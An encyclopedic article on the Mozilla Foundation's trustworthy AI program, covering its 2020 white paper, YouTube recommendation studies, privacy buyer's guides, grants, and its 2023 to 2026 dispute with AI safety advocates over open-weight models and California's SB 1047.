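# Mozilla's Trustworthy AI Program and Its Public AI Agenda

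## The 2020 white paper and its plan for changing consumer AI

Mozilla is a group of organisations best known for the Firefox web browser. The Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit that makes grants, supports fellows and runs public campaigns, heads the group and owns the Mozilla Corporation, which makes Firefox. In December 2020 the Foundation published *Creating Trustworthy AI*, a white paper by Becca Ricks and Mark Surman, the Foundation's executive director. The paper discusses how to improve the way AI in everyday internet products, such as search engines, social networks and shopping sites, affects people. On its release, Mozilla called the paper more an action plan than a piece of research, and said it would guide the Foundation's research, advocacy and grantmaking.

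### Why a browser maker turned to AI

The Foundation chose AI while looking for a narrower goal. In 2016 it had set out to build a movement for a healthier internet. According to Mozilla's *Foundation/AI*, a planning page on its public wiki, a review in September 2018 found that strategy too broad and called for more specific, measurable direction. Staff drew up a shortlist of four possible goals and recommended one, "better machine decision making", to the board. By March 2019 they had renamed it "trustworthy AI". In April they narrowed it to consumer technology, and by August they had decided to pursue agency and accountability. Open source was also a candidate that spring but was not chosen.

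Mozilla publicly explained its focus on AI by referring to its founding. In 1998 the web was setting the direction of computing, so Mozilla built a browser and worked on web standards. By 2020, Mozilla argued, large stores of data, algorithms and ever-present sensors were setting that direction instead. It therefore saw the question of whether people control what happens to their data as a new form of the old question about keeping the web open.

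Mozilla said it was shifting the $20 million or more it spent each year on movement building towards trustworthy AI. An earlier Mozilla project page put the share at about 60% of program resources, so the sum may have been nearer $12 million.

### Drafting in the open

Mozilla staff spent twelve months during 2019 talking with experts, reading, and trying out AI-themed campaigns and projects, according to Mozilla's *Introduction to the Theory of Change*. The release post gives the period as eighteen months, which fits if the count starts in November 2018, when Mozilla chose its goal. In May 2020 staff published version 0.9 of the white paper for anyone to criticise. Mozilla's *Request for comment* took its name from the process internet engineers have long used to develop technical standards, and invited responses until September.

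Two months into the feedback period, Mozilla's *AI white paper reflecting on the feedback we've received so far* (2020) sorted the responses into five groups. Some readers could not tell what counted as consumer technology, since governments and police forces use consumer products too. Amazon's Ring doorbells, for instance, shared data with police departments. A second group wanted racial justice to be far more prominent, and a third found the examples too Western. Machine learning practitioners asked for more technical accuracy. The last group objected that the draft assumed AI could be made good, when perhaps some systems should never be built or deployed.

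Mozilla reported in December that, in response to the comments, it had sharpened its definitions of "AI" and "consumer technology", given racial justice more weight and included a wider range of viewpoints. In the summer it had written that the paper must acknowledge that some systems should not exist, but its list of changes did not include this point. Some of the Western tilt also remained, and Mozilla conceded in the final text that many examples still came from the EU and the US.

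The early critics were a friendly group. In its summer post, Mozilla thanked nine outside organizations, including the European Commission and the Open Society Foundations, and eighteen of its own current or former fellows. None of the nine was a large technology company. Staff consulted people from industry while developing the plan, but little of the published feedback can be traced to the companies whose practices Mozilla hoped to change.

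### What "trustworthy AI" means, and which AI

Mozilla defines trustworthy AI as AI that is "demonstrably worthy of trust", built with regard for accountability, agency, and individual and collective well-being. It took the term from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an advisory body to the European Commission, and preferred it to alternatives such as "ethical" or "responsible" AI. Because of the word "demonstrably", a product that treats its users well qualifies only if someone can show that it does. The definition does not specify how to test this or who should do it, and much of the rest of the plan is an attempt to supply both.

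In the white paper, Mozilla defines "AI" broadly, from simple algorithms and automation to complex machine learning, and includes the people who maintain the systems. In 2020 that mostly meant software that ranks, recommends, recognises and decides. Mozilla limited its scope to general-purpose internet products for a wide audience: social media, search, ride-sharing apps, smart home devices and wearables, online shops, and lending and hiring platforms.

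The plan mostly excluded government surveillance, police facial recognition and automated weapons, which Mozilla left to groups such as the ACLU, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. Mozilla reasoned that people often get used to a technology as consumers before governments adopt it for higher-stakes purposes, so work on consumer products would also affect government uses. The doorbell case shows that consumer and government uses are connected, but it gives less reason to think that a more trustworthy doorbell would restrain a police force with its own suppliers.

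### The seven challenges

Mozilla's *Executive Summary* lists seven problems with the way companies develop AI. (The release post mentions eight, and Mozilla's *Trustworthy AI White Paper* (2020), the web record of the publication, prints the climate as an item of its own.)

The first problem in the white paper is monopoly, because only a handful of companies have the resources to build AI. The claim rests on a feedback loop. A service with many users collects a lot of data about what they click, watch and buy. Its engineers use that data to train better models, which make the service more attractive and bring in more users and more data. A newcomer with an equally good algorithm lacks the data, so its product is worse and users stay away. The strength of the loop depends on how much an extra user's data still improves the model, and for many tasks the gain shrinks as the data grows.

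The same loop explains much of the second challenge, data privacy and governance, because companies that gain from having more data have a reason to collect it invasively and to share it.

The comments improved the argument about bias, the third challenge. Bias is usually blamed on datasets that reflect existing prejudice, but data scientists told Mozilla that the choices of the people who build and test a model matter as well. If a team decides that 99.99% accuracy is good enough, it accepts that the model will fail 0.01% of people. That is 400,000 of the four billion people whom Mozilla counted as daily users of consumer internet technology. A single accuracy figure doesn't show who those people are, and if most of them belong to one minority, the team has built a discriminatory product while meeting its target.

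The fourth challenge is accountability and transparency. Many companies do not let outsiders see how their systems work, so nobody can hold them responsible. Here too, commenters asked Mozilla for a distinction, this time between transparency and explainability. Transparency can mean openness about the decisions that went into a model, or a plain summary of what the model does. Explainability means being able to give a reason for a particular output. A bank could publish a full account of how it built its lending model and still be unable to tell an applicant why the model rejected her.

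The fifth and sixth challenges concern how the industry works. Mozilla wrote that companies build and release products so fast that nobody questions the values and assumptions that go into them. It also pointed to AI's hidden reliance on poorly protected workers who maintain the systems, and on the energy and raw materials that computing consumes.

Safety and security come last among the seven challenges, and Mozilla used the words in a narrower sense than in most later debates about AI. It warned that "bad actors" would exploit AI systems to carry out more sophisticated attacks. Automated attacks and disinformation are typical cases of such malicious use. None of the challenges, as Mozilla summarised them, concerns a highly capable system that escapes its developers' control. The closest comment in the published feedback was that some systems should never be deployed, for reasons of fairness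 and explainability.

### From activities to a better world

To address these problems, Mozilla used a theory of change, a planning tool common among charities that maps how an organisation's activities lead, through intermediate outcomes, to the long-term result it wants. Mozilla stated that result as "In a world of AI, consumer technology enriches the lives of human beings." The sentence closely follows one in the 2007 Mozilla Manifesto, with consumer technology in place of the internet.

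The goal rests on two principles, agency and accountability. Agency means that designers build AI so that people can understand and control how a product treats them and their data. Accountability means that companies answer for AI that discriminates, abuses data or makes people unsafe. Mozilla described agency as a proactive principle to build in from the start, and accountability as a reactive way to respond when things go wrong. It wanted both because it expected that there would always be some harmful products and bad actors, even if design norms improved.

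Mozilla then listed four medium-term outcomes, which it later called levers. Under each, it placed four short-term outcomes as signs of progress. The timeframe on the wiki for these short-term outcomes was one to three years.

| Medium-term outcome | Short-term outcomes |
|---|---|
| **Industry norms:** the people who build AI increasingly follow trustworthy AI guidelines | Best practices emerge; builders learn to think critically about their work and employers seek them out; a wider range of people share in design; investment grows |
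| **Products:** early adopters take up trustworthy products and services | New technologies and forms of data governance become building blocks; many AI products are transparent; entrepreneurs and investors back other business models; artists and journalists help the public to criticise and imagine AI |
| **Consumer demand:** people choose trustworthy products, and demand them where none exist | Products reach new markets and groups; consumers think harder about what they use; citizens press companies to answer for their AI; civil society groups take up the subject |
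| **Regulation:** new and existing laws make AI more trustworthy | Governments gain the vision and capacity to regulate; authorities enforce existing laws, such as the EU's data protection regulation, more widely; regulators get the data they need; governments fund and buy trustworthy AI |

The levers depend on one another. Mozilla admitted that consumer demand, the third lever, would not change incentives enough by itself, so it needs the fourth, regulation. Regulators in turn can require only what engineers know how to build.

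The new forms of data governance in the second row address the monopoly loop most directly. They include the data trust, in which a trustee manages data on behalf of the people it describes, and the data cooperative, in which members control it jointly. If either worked at scale, a small developer could get good data without first having a billion users. Mozilla, as a privacy organisation, had long taken respect for users to mean collecting little or nothing about them. It now wanted ways to protect people that included collecting and using their data.

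Mozilla set no threshold for any of the sixteen signs, so "increased investment" could mean one new fund or a thousand. Mozilla also presented the map as a task for many organisations, so no single result would show whether its own share of the work had succeeded.

The Foundation's objectives for 2020 were more concrete, and one of them illustrates the whole chain. Mozilla planned to persuade 25,000 people to share their stories or browsing data with it. On YouTube, for example, where Mozilla was already campaigning against misinformation in recommendations, users cannot see what the site recommends to anyone else. If thousands of users pool what they have seen, researchers can look for patterns, and campaigners can take evidence to the company and the press. This produces a short-term outcome, citizens who can press a company to answer for its AI. If the pressure lasts, people start to demand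 better recommendations or leave for a service that has them, which is the medium-term outcome on consumer demand. YouTube then has a commercial reason to change its software, the company has answered for the harm, and its product is a little closer to enriching people's lives.

The early steps in this process are easy to measure. The other targets under the same objective, three million page views and 75,000 new subscribers, also measure an audience. The later step, in which an informed public is supposed to get a company to change, is doubtful. People can leave YouTube only if there is a comparable alternative, and if the monopoly argument is right, there will not be one.

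### The browser precedent

Mozilla's confidence that its plan could work came largely from its own history. In the early 2000s, as Mozilla tells it, regulators reined in Microsoft's use of Windows to create a monopoly for its Internet Explorer browser. Open source developers built Firefox, web developers adopted common standards so that applications ran in any browser, and consumers flocked to both. Each of the plan's four levers has a counterpart in this story.

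The sequence of events only partly supports it. In 2001 a US appeals court upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, but overturned an order to split the company. Internet Explorer kept gaining share afterwards. Firefox 1.0 appeared in November 2004 and gave web developers a good reason to stop writing for a single browser. Open source and open standards reopened the market, but Google, a very rich company, then took most of it with Chrome, which overtook Internet Explorer worldwide in 2012.

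AI in 2020 resembled the browser market of the Internet Explorer era in some ways. A few firms dominated, and regulators and developers were restless. Important parts of the technology were also public. *Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI*, the Foundation's later progress report (Surman, Bdeir and colleagues, 2024), notes that Google had widely released its TensorFlow software and its paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Lock-in had a parallel too, because websites written for Internet Explorer drew users to it, and its many users gave developers a reason to write for it.

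The comparison with browsers is weakest on the cost of computing. A browser runs on its user's own machine, and once it is written, another copy costs almost nothing. A large AI model takes a great many processors to train and uses more of them for each answer. Volunteers can contribute code but not the data centres this requires. Mozilla invested $30 million in a startup, Mozilla.ai, to counter the dominance of companies such as Microsoft and Google, according to ITPro's *Inside Mozilla’s mission to champion 'trustworthy' AI development*. That pays for a good engineering team but very little of the infrastructure its rivals own. Some companies have since narrowed the gap by releasing models they had already paid to train, such as Meta's Llama, but a newcomer that relies on these models needs those companies to keep releasing them.

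Anyone who disliked Internet Explorer could install Firefox in a few minutes, but a job applicant cannot choose the software that sorts her application, because the employer is the customer. Consumer demand therefore has little influence on the lending and hiring platforms that Mozilla included in its scope, and changing them depends almost entirely on law.

Mozilla cited Gmail and Facebook as examples of what the open web made possible, but their owners were among the companies whose hold over data the white paper was meant to loosen. Openness in one layer of the technology had allowed a new concentration of power in the layer above it, a warning that Mozilla did not draw from the precedent.

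In February 2024, three years after the white paper, Surman and colleagues reported that the market had moved in the wrong direction. AI had become more closed and more concentrated, and large technology companies were funding AI developers partly to strengthen their cloud computing businesses. Surman and colleagues kept the two principles and the four levers, but added that they had "come to believe" open source and broad market access were key to both agency and accountability, which brought the candidate passed over in 2019 back near the centre of the plan.

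## Grants, fellowships and campaigns, 2019 to 2024

The Foundation's best-documented work under its plan is a pair of studies of YouTube. In 2019 Mozilla published 28 stories from people who regretted where the site's recommendations had led them. One parent described a ten-year-old who searched for dance videos, found others promoting extreme dieting, and began to restrict her eating. Such stories can't show how often this happens, and YouTube gave outsiders no data to measure it, so Mozilla asked YouTube's users for their data.

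### What people regretted watching

Volunteers donated their data through RegretsReporter, an extension for the Firefox and Chrome browsers. If they regretted watching a video, they could click an icon and fill in a short form. The extension then sent Mozilla the video's title, description and view count, and recorded whether the volunteer had reached it through a recommendation, a search or some other route. Volunteers could also share up to five YouTube pages they had loaded beforehand. The extension counted all the videos they watched, without recording which ones, so that Mozilla could calculate how common regrets were.

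In 2020, the Foundation hoped to get stories or browsing data from 25,000 people. According to Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021), 37,380 people installed the extension, but only 1,662 of them filed a report. They sent 3,362 reports from 91 countries between July 2020 and May 2021.

Mozilla deliberately left "regret" undefined, and separately asked whether the videos broke YouTube's own rules. A team of 41 research assistants employed by the University of Exeter assessed 1,141 of the reports against the site's Community Guidelines. They judged that 12.2% of the videos, or about 140, should not be on YouTube or should not be in its recommendations. Misinformation made up about a third of these rule-breaking videos. The rest of the videos assessed had upset or annoyed someone, but the assistants did not place them in either category.

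Mozilla's main finding was that 71% of the reports concerned videos YouTube had recommended. Tubefilter (2021) relayed the journalist Casey Newton's objection that most regrets would come from recommendations anyway, since YouTube's product chief had said in 2018 that they drove at least 70% of viewing time. The reporting rates are more useful. Volunteers reported 13.9 of every 10,000 recommended videos they watched, against 9.6 of every 10,000 they found by searching. The rate for recommended videos was about 45% higher, although Mozilla gave the difference as 40%. Hackett (2021) noted in *YouTube video recommendations stir regrets, Mozilla finds* that people are less likely to regret something they went looking for, so part of the gap may have nothing to do with the algorithm.

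When volunteers shared the trail of videos they had watched before a regretted recommendation, the assistants judged the recommendation completely unrelated to those videos in 43.3% of cases. One volunteer was watching an Art Garfunkel music video when YouTube suggested a video "exposing" the moderator of a Trump debate. Mozilla also found that 189 of the recommended videos, which had collected 160 million views between them, were no longer on YouTube by June 2021. Some had broken the site's rules, but YouTube showed no reason for nearly 40% of the removals.

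Regrets were 60% more frequent in countries where English is not the main language, at 17.5 per 10,000 videos compared with 11.0. Mozilla suspected that YouTube enforced its rules less well in languages other than English, but acknowledged that cultural differences in reporting could also explain the gap.

YouTube replied that it had made more than 30 changes in the past year to reduce harmful recommendations, and that "borderline" content, which comes close to breaking the rules, now accounted for well under 1% of what people watched through recommendations. This is consistent with Mozilla's result of 13.9 in 10,000, or 0.14%. They disagreed over whether such a share is small on a site where people watch a billion hours a day, and over who gets to check the company's number. YouTube did not publish how it identified borderline videos.

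Mozilla acknowledged that its volunteers were not typical YouTube users and that each defined regret in their own way. Pollack Media's *YouTube recommendations serve up most videos viewers wish they'd never seen* pointed out that the extension worked only in desktop browsers, although phones account for more than 70% of YouTube viewing time. The volunteers probably also left a lot unreported. YouTube estimated that about 17 of every 10,000 views went to videos that broke its rules, while Mozilla's figures imply that volunteers reported fewer than two such videos per 10,000 recommendations watched.

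### Whether YouTube's buttons work

Mozilla's second study was an experiment to test how much influence YouTube's user controls give people over their recommendations. YouTube tells users who dislike their recommendations to press "Dislike", "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel", or to delete videos from their watch history.

A new version of RegretsReporter put a "Stop Recommending" button on every video. Mozilla's *Quantitative study* explains that the extension randomly assigned each participant to one of six groups. In four of them, pressing the button sent YouTube one of four feedback signals. In the control group, the same button sent nothing. The last group had no button, so that Mozilla could test whether an easier control made people give more feedback. Mozilla analysed data from 22,722 people between December 2021 and June 2022, of whom 6,147 rejected at least one video.

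Mozilla measured the effect by pairing each rejected video with every video that YouTube later recommended to the same person. If the two videos were too similar, the pair counted as a bad recommendation. Twenty-four research assistants labelled 44,434 pairs, and Mozilla used their labels to train a machine learning model that assessed the rest of the 163 million pairs.

In the control group, about 2.3% of pairs were bad. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* gives the share of bad recommendations that each signal prevented:

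| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

These percentages come from pairs that people labelled. Mozilla used its model to help pick most of them, because random pairs rarely match. The percentages are therefore more reliable for comparing the groups than for describing everything YouTube recommends. As a rough guide, someone in the control group who rejected one video and then received 1,000 recommendations would see about 23 similar ones. If the 43% reduction held everywhere, "Don't recommend channel" would cut that to about 13.

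Mozilla called the controls "meager and inadequate". YouTube's spokeswoman, Elena Hernandez, objected that they "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers, according to the Washington Examiner's *YouTube ‘dislike’ button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds*. YouTube's objection had merit, since Mozilla counted any similar video as a failure while conceding in its methods that one press of a button perhaps shouldn't suppress a whole subject. "Don't recommend channel" did much better at blocking the rejected channel itself. In Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, that channel's share of recommendations was 0.1% with the button, compared with 0.4% in the control group, though a user who presses it can reasonably expect none.

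*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023), an independent study, used automated accounts instead of volunteers. Each account watched 40 videos on one topic, such as the alt-right or atheism that attacks religion, and then repeated a single action to remove that topic from its recommendations. "Not interested", the weakest control in Mozilla's experiment, worked best, removing 88% of the unwanted recommendations from the homepage. None of the actions had much effect on the recommendations beside a playing video.

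Both results can be right. The automated accounts pressed the button repeatedly on one topic and did not go on watching similar videos. Mozilla's volunteers pressed it when they chose to and may have kept watching such videos. Liu and colleagues noted this weakness but credited Mozilla with a large sample and realistic conditions. A determined person can probably clear unwanted videos from a homepage, but someone who objects only occasionally will see little change.

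The evidence for making the controls easier to find is stronger. In a survey by Liu and colleagues, 44% of 300 American users did not know that the "Not interested" control existed. Mozilla's more visible button roughly doubled feedback, from 23 to 50 signals per 1,000 videos with the heaviest users excluded, and did not reduce how much people watched.

Random assignment made the groups comparable with one another but not with the public, because all the participants had chosen to install a tool for reporting complaints about YouTube. Tubefilter (2022) added that Mozilla had a commercial motive because Firefox competes with Google's Chrome. But Mozilla also has a financial interest in good relations with Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Firefox.

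### A buyer's guide to privacy

*Privacy Not Included*, which Mozilla launched in 2017, is a buyer's guide that rates apps and connected devices on privacy instead of price or performance. It was Mozilla's most direct attempt to create consumer demand for privacy, and some companies responded to it.

Recovery Record, an app for people with eating disorders, is the clearest case of a company making changes after Mozilla's criticism. In 2022 Mozilla reviewed 27 mental health apps and gave 23 of them its warning label. Mozilla's *Getting private mental health and prayer apps rush to revise privacy policies* reports that Recovery Record then removed vague exceptions from its privacy policy, including one that allowed sharing with a user's "permission". The company also stated that it would not sell or share data with third parties for direct marketing, and began requiring passwords of at least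 eight characters. Some apps in the review had accepted "1" as a password. The changes came soon after the review and addressed points Mozilla had raised, so the review very likely prompted them. Any user can verify the password rule, but reviewers who mostly read policies can't see whether the company handles data on its servers as the new policy promises.

The guide's most famous edition could not recommend a single car to shoppers. *Privacy nightmare on wheels* (2023) reports that all 25 car brands Mozilla reviewed in 2023 failed. Nissan's privacy policy allowed it to collect data about drivers' sexual activity. The company told journalists that it complied with "all applicable laws", and Mozilla (2023) conceded that carmakers mostly did, since the US had no general federal privacy law.

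Carmakers had little reason to fear losing customers to one another, and Mozilla turned to lawmakers instead. In December 2023 Senator Ed Markey cited Mozilla's research in letters to 14 car companies. He published their answers in February 2024, said they gave him "little comfort", and called on the Federal Trade Commission to investigate.

### Fellows, audits and technology grants

Mozilla also paid other people to examine AI systems. Surman and colleagues reported in 2024 that more than 50 Trustworthy AI Fellows had studied the effects of AI on society since 2019, on subjects from race in dating apps to AI in rural communities. The best-known is Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a computer scientist who works on algorithm audits. In an audit, an outsider feeds a system many inputs and compares the outputs to look for patterns of failure, without needing to see the code.

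Raji had evidence that public audits can change companies' behaviour. In 2019, before her fellowship, she and Joy Buolamwini retested commercial face analysis products that an earlier audit had publicly criticised for misclassifying darker-skinned women. The companies named in that audit had sharply reduced their errors. Products from Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not covered, performed much worse.

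Such audits took specialist skill and a lot of improvisation, so Raji led Mozilla's Open Source Audit Tooling project to map the available tools and find what was missing. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, including Raji and another Mozilla fellow, Abeba Birhane, published the results in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024). They interviewed 35 audit practitioners and catalogued 390 tools. Many of the tools helped to set standards or measure a system's performance, but far fewer helped auditors to discover harms or get a company to act on their findings. Accountability, as Mozilla meant it, requires somebody with the power to demand an answer, so better measurement covers only part of it.

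The Mozilla Technology Fund has supported open source projects since 2022, including Countering Tenant Screening, which looks for discrimination in the software that landlords use to vet applicants. In 2023 the Mozilla Foundation committed $1.3 million to technical projects through this fund, its Data Futures Lab and related grants.

Two studies by Mozilla's own researchers looked at AI from the companies' side. For one, *AI Transparency in Practice* (2023), Ramak Molavi Vasse'i and Jesse McCrosky surveyed and interviewed people who build AI systems. The builders mostly cared about accuracy and finding bugs, and seldom prioritized helping people affected by a decision, such as rejected loan applicants, to understand it.

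Stefan Baack's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024) is about Common Crawl, a small nonprofit that copies billions of web pages and gives the collection away. Baack interviewed its staff, read its public documents and checked the training data of 47 language models released between 2019 and 2023. At least 30 of the models had used Common Crawl, which supplied more than 80% of the training text for OpenAI's GPT-3, measured in tokens. Common Crawl deliberately leaves hate speech in, because some researchers want to study it, and expects model builders to do their own filtering. Baack found that many relied on crude methods such as lists of banned words, which miss a lot of harmful text and remove harmless pages about gay and transgender people. Although nobody had taken responsibility for the collection's contents, it did let small developers train models without data from a billion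 users of their own, as Mozilla had hoped shared data would.

### Ethics in computing courses

The plan aimed to change norms by reaching engineers before they were hired. In 2018, Mozilla and three other funders announced the Responsible Computer Science Challenge, to pay universities to build ethics into their computing courses instead of leaving it to a separate class. The first awards, in 2019, totaled $2.4 million for 17 projects in the US. The program later dropped "Science" from its name and expanded to Kenya and India.

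Surman and colleagues put its funding at $2.7 million for 33 institutions, or about $80,000 each. An appendix to their paper describes that sum as the amount for 2023, so the figure may leave out the first round. The appendix also lists "thousands of students" as the result. That measures the courses' reach, but the theory behind the grants was that graduates would build different software, or refuse to build some of it. To test this, someone would have to follow graduates into their jobs and compare them with colleagues who had taken ordinary courses.

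### Access to platform data in Europe

Mozilla used the 2021 YouTube study to ask lawmakers to make platforms let independent researchers examine their recommendation systems, and to give legal protection to researchers who collect data without a platform's permission.

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in October 2022, met much of the first request. Under Article 40, platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must give approved researchers the data they need to study risks such as the spread of illegal content. The rule came from the European Commission, which had included data access in its proposal of December 2020, seven months before the study. Mozilla cited that proposal as an example for other governments.

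Lobbying could more easily influence the details. The Commission had proposed limiting data access to researchers at academic institutions, but the final law also opened publicly accessible data to researchers at nonprofits. Mozilla was one of many groups that wanted access extended beyond universities, so it can claim some credit for the change, but its share cannot be measured. The law did not include the general legal protection for researchers who scrape platforms.

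In September 2023, YouTube announced that it would give civil society researchers access to data, which Surman and colleagues claimed as another success "following a multi-year campaign by Mozilla". The announcement came weeks after the Act's obligations began to apply to YouTube. The law is the simpler explanation, though the campaign may have shaped how the company chose to comply.

### Mozilla's own verdict

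In February 2024 Surman and colleagues went through the four levers and found progress and gaps in each.

| Lever | Progress they cited | Gaps they admitted |
|---|---|---|
| **Industry norms** | Independent research institutes, prominent fellows and new university courses | Guidelines for building AI remained unsettled, and Google and Meta had cut spending on diversity |
| **Products** | Hundreds of open models; $4 million from Mozilla Ventures, its investment fund, for young companies | Open models were still too hard to use and trust, and computing power cost too much |
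| **Consumer demand** | Limits on AI in Hollywood union contracts; more than 500,000 people involved in Mozilla's campaigns since 2021 | No wave of mainstream products gave people a real choice, and most casual users did not ask whether a system was trustworthy |
| **Regulation** | Agreement in principle on the EU's AI Act; a US executive order on AI | Rules lagged behind the technology, and large companies had too much influence on the debate |

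The gaps Mozilla reported are more informative than the successes, because it had no reason to exaggerate them. Much of the progress was other people's work. Screenwriters and actors, for example, won their AI clauses by striking for months, with little involvement from Mozilla. Slack, the workplace messaging service, is a better example of Mozilla's own influence, since it introduced a blocking feature in July 2023 after a campaign that Mozilla led. Surman and colleagues also said that Mozilla and its allies had "successfully pushed" for binding rules on foundation models in the AI Act, but did not say which of their proposals lawmakers adopted. They also did not say which of the sixteen short-term outcomes from 2020 had come about.

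The size of the grants helps to explain the gap in products. Surman and colleagues put the price of a high-end AI processor at up to $30,000 and noted that training a model like GPT-4 takes thousands of them. At $30,000 each, all the technical grants of 2023 together would have bought about 43 processors.

Some of the progress was also short-lived. President Trump revoked the US executive order in January 2025. Mozilla bought Fakespot, a service that detects fake product reviews, in May 2023 and presented it as a model for giving consumers real choices, but shut it down in 2025.

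### The cuts of November 2024

In February, Surman and colleagues wrote that Mozilla was increasing its resources for helping policymakers. In November, the Foundation cut 30% of its staff and closed its advocacy and global programs divisions, according to Engadget's *Mozilla Foundation cuts 30 percent of its staff* (2024), which cited an internal email from Nabiha Syed, by then the Foundation's executive director. Mozilla's spokesman, Brandon Borrman, said the reorganisation was meant to increase "agility and impact" and involved ending some of the work the Foundation had historically pursued.

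Borrman later added that advocacy remained "a central tenet" of the Foundation's work and that it was revisiting its approach. But the Foundation had relied on campaigns to turn research into pressure on companies and lawmakers, in its work on YouTube and again with the carmakers. Without a division to run them, it would need another way to use evidence to change products or laws, which was already the weakest step in its theory of change.

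## The dispute over open models and AI safety, 2023 to 2026

In October 2023, just before the UK government's AI Safety Summit, Mozilla and Columbia University published an open letter defending public access to powerful AI models. More than 1,800 people eventually signed it. In the 2020 white paper, "safety" had mostly meant protection from bad actors exploiting consumer products. The summit was about severe harm from highly capable AI, such as catastrophic misuse or loss of human control. Some people who worked on those risks wanted to limit the open release of models, but Mozilla thought such limits would make AI more dangerous.

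The dispute is mostly about open-weight models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and run the model, even if the developer doesn't publish the data and code. A closed model's weights stay private, so people can use it only through a service its developer controls.

### The Joint Statement

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* gave three reasons for openness: independent researchers could study what models can do and what harm they cause, the public and regulators could scrutinise large systems and hold their makers to account, and newcomers who wanted to build responsible AI would face lower barriers to entry. The first two are arguments about safety, but the third helps safety only if the newcomers are more careful than the incumbents.

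The signers conceded that malicious people could abuse open models and that "ill-equipped developers" could deploy them badly, but said the same was true of proprietary technology. They called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that tight proprietary control was the only protection from society-scale harm. That view is easier to attack than the case for withholding a few dangerous models, which doesn't require believing that secrecy is the only safeguard. The fact that people abuse both kinds of model also doesn't show that they abuse them equally.

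The broad list of names included the journalist Maria Ressa, Deborah Raji and the security expert Bruce Schneier, but also Yann LeCun of Meta and Arthur Mensch of Mistral, whose companies released open-weight models and had a commercial stake in the outcome.

A week later, in Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023), Surman and a co-author proposed regulation, open markets and open source as a path between "unbridled optimism" and "existential fear". They opposed licensing large language models, arguing that it would concentrate the industry further, and warned against shutting down open source AI "in response to speculative fears". They also acknowledged that open source would not solve every problem, and called for work on responsible ways to release models.

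### Mozilla and American rules

Mozilla supported regulating open developers. In *AI Insight Forum*, a written submission to the US Senate, Surman (2023) said that binding rules should apply to them too and that every project could meet "minimum criteria of responsible release". He didn't say what the criteria should be. He was also sceptical of regulating only the companies that build applications, because some faults, such as bias, enter a model during its original development.

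Four months later, Mozilla's emphasis had changed. When the US Commerce Department asked for comments on open-weight models, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, organised a letter with nearly 50 signatories. According to Mozilla's summary (2024), the signatories asked the government to focus more on applications than on models, and to judge open models by their marginal risk, meaning the danger they pose beyond that of closed models. In July the department advised the government to monitor open models' risks but not yet to restrict them.

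California's SB 1047, introduced by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It required their developers to test for and guard against "critical harms" such as mass casualties or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reported critics' worry that liability would discourage companies like Meta from releasing weights, since a company can't control how other people modify a model it has published. Wiener made concessions. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), amendments limited key requirements to models "controlled by the developer" and set a $10 million threshold for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. Anyone who spent more than that on fine-tuning would be responsible for the result. But removing safeguards costs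 far less than $10 million, so the original developer could still face claims over the cheap modifications that most worried the bill's supporters.

On August 8, 2024, Mozilla joined Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds them, in a letter asking for significant changes to the bill's structure (Mozilla, 2024). They called the required "reasonable assurance" against critical harm too vague, and compared a model's developer to the maker of a word processor, who can't promise that nobody will type a ransom note on it. The comparison works for crimes that need no help from the software, but not for the case the bill addressed, in which a model supplies expertise that the criminal lacks.

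The letter praised the bill's plan for a public computing cluster. But after the legislature passed SB 1047, Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) said the bill would make AI "less safe — not more" and asked Governor Gavin Newsom to "pursue alternatives". Mozilla did not use the word "veto", but it appeared to be asking for one. Newsom vetoed the bill in September, mainly because it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how risky their uses were. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who also signed the Joint Statement, wrote "We won!" in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*.

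### The case against releasing dangerous weights

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the bill's best-known advocates. With Geoffrey Hinton, Lawrence Lessig and Stuart Russell, he called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) pointed out that it had no licensing regime and did not require anyone to get a government agency's permission before training a model. Mozilla's strongest objection of 2023 therefore did not apply to the bill. Bengio (2024) described himself as a lifelong supporter of open source, but did not see it as "an end in itself that is always good no matter the circumstances".

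The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, gives the full argument. Once a developer releases a model's weights, they "cannot be recalled". Websites can take down their copies, which stops casual users, but a determined person can find or keep another. Anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards, such as by retraining the model on harmful examples, and nobody can monitor how they use it. If the developer discovers a flaw, it can publish a corrected version but can't make people install it.

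Because a release is permanent, one severe misuse may outweigh many benefits. Suppose that publishing a model is worth $10 billion to its users but has a 1% chance of helping someone start a pandemic that costs $10 trillion. The expected loss is $100 billion, ten times the benefit. If the chance is 0.01%, the expected loss falls to $1 billion and the release is worthwhile. Nobody can measure such a probability well, so people who agree on every other number can still disagree about the release.

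The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also identifies a weakness in Mozilla's preferred test, which is that small increases in marginal risk can add up. If each new open model makes attackers only 5% more capable than the last one did, every release looks harmless, but after 20 releases attackers are more than two and a half times as capable as when they started.

The report also acknowledges that open models have real benefits. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and open weights let people who could never afford that adapt one to a neglected language or keep medical records on their own machines. The report accepts that these benefits may outweigh the risk for models too weak to be dangerous.

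### Two convenings at Columbia

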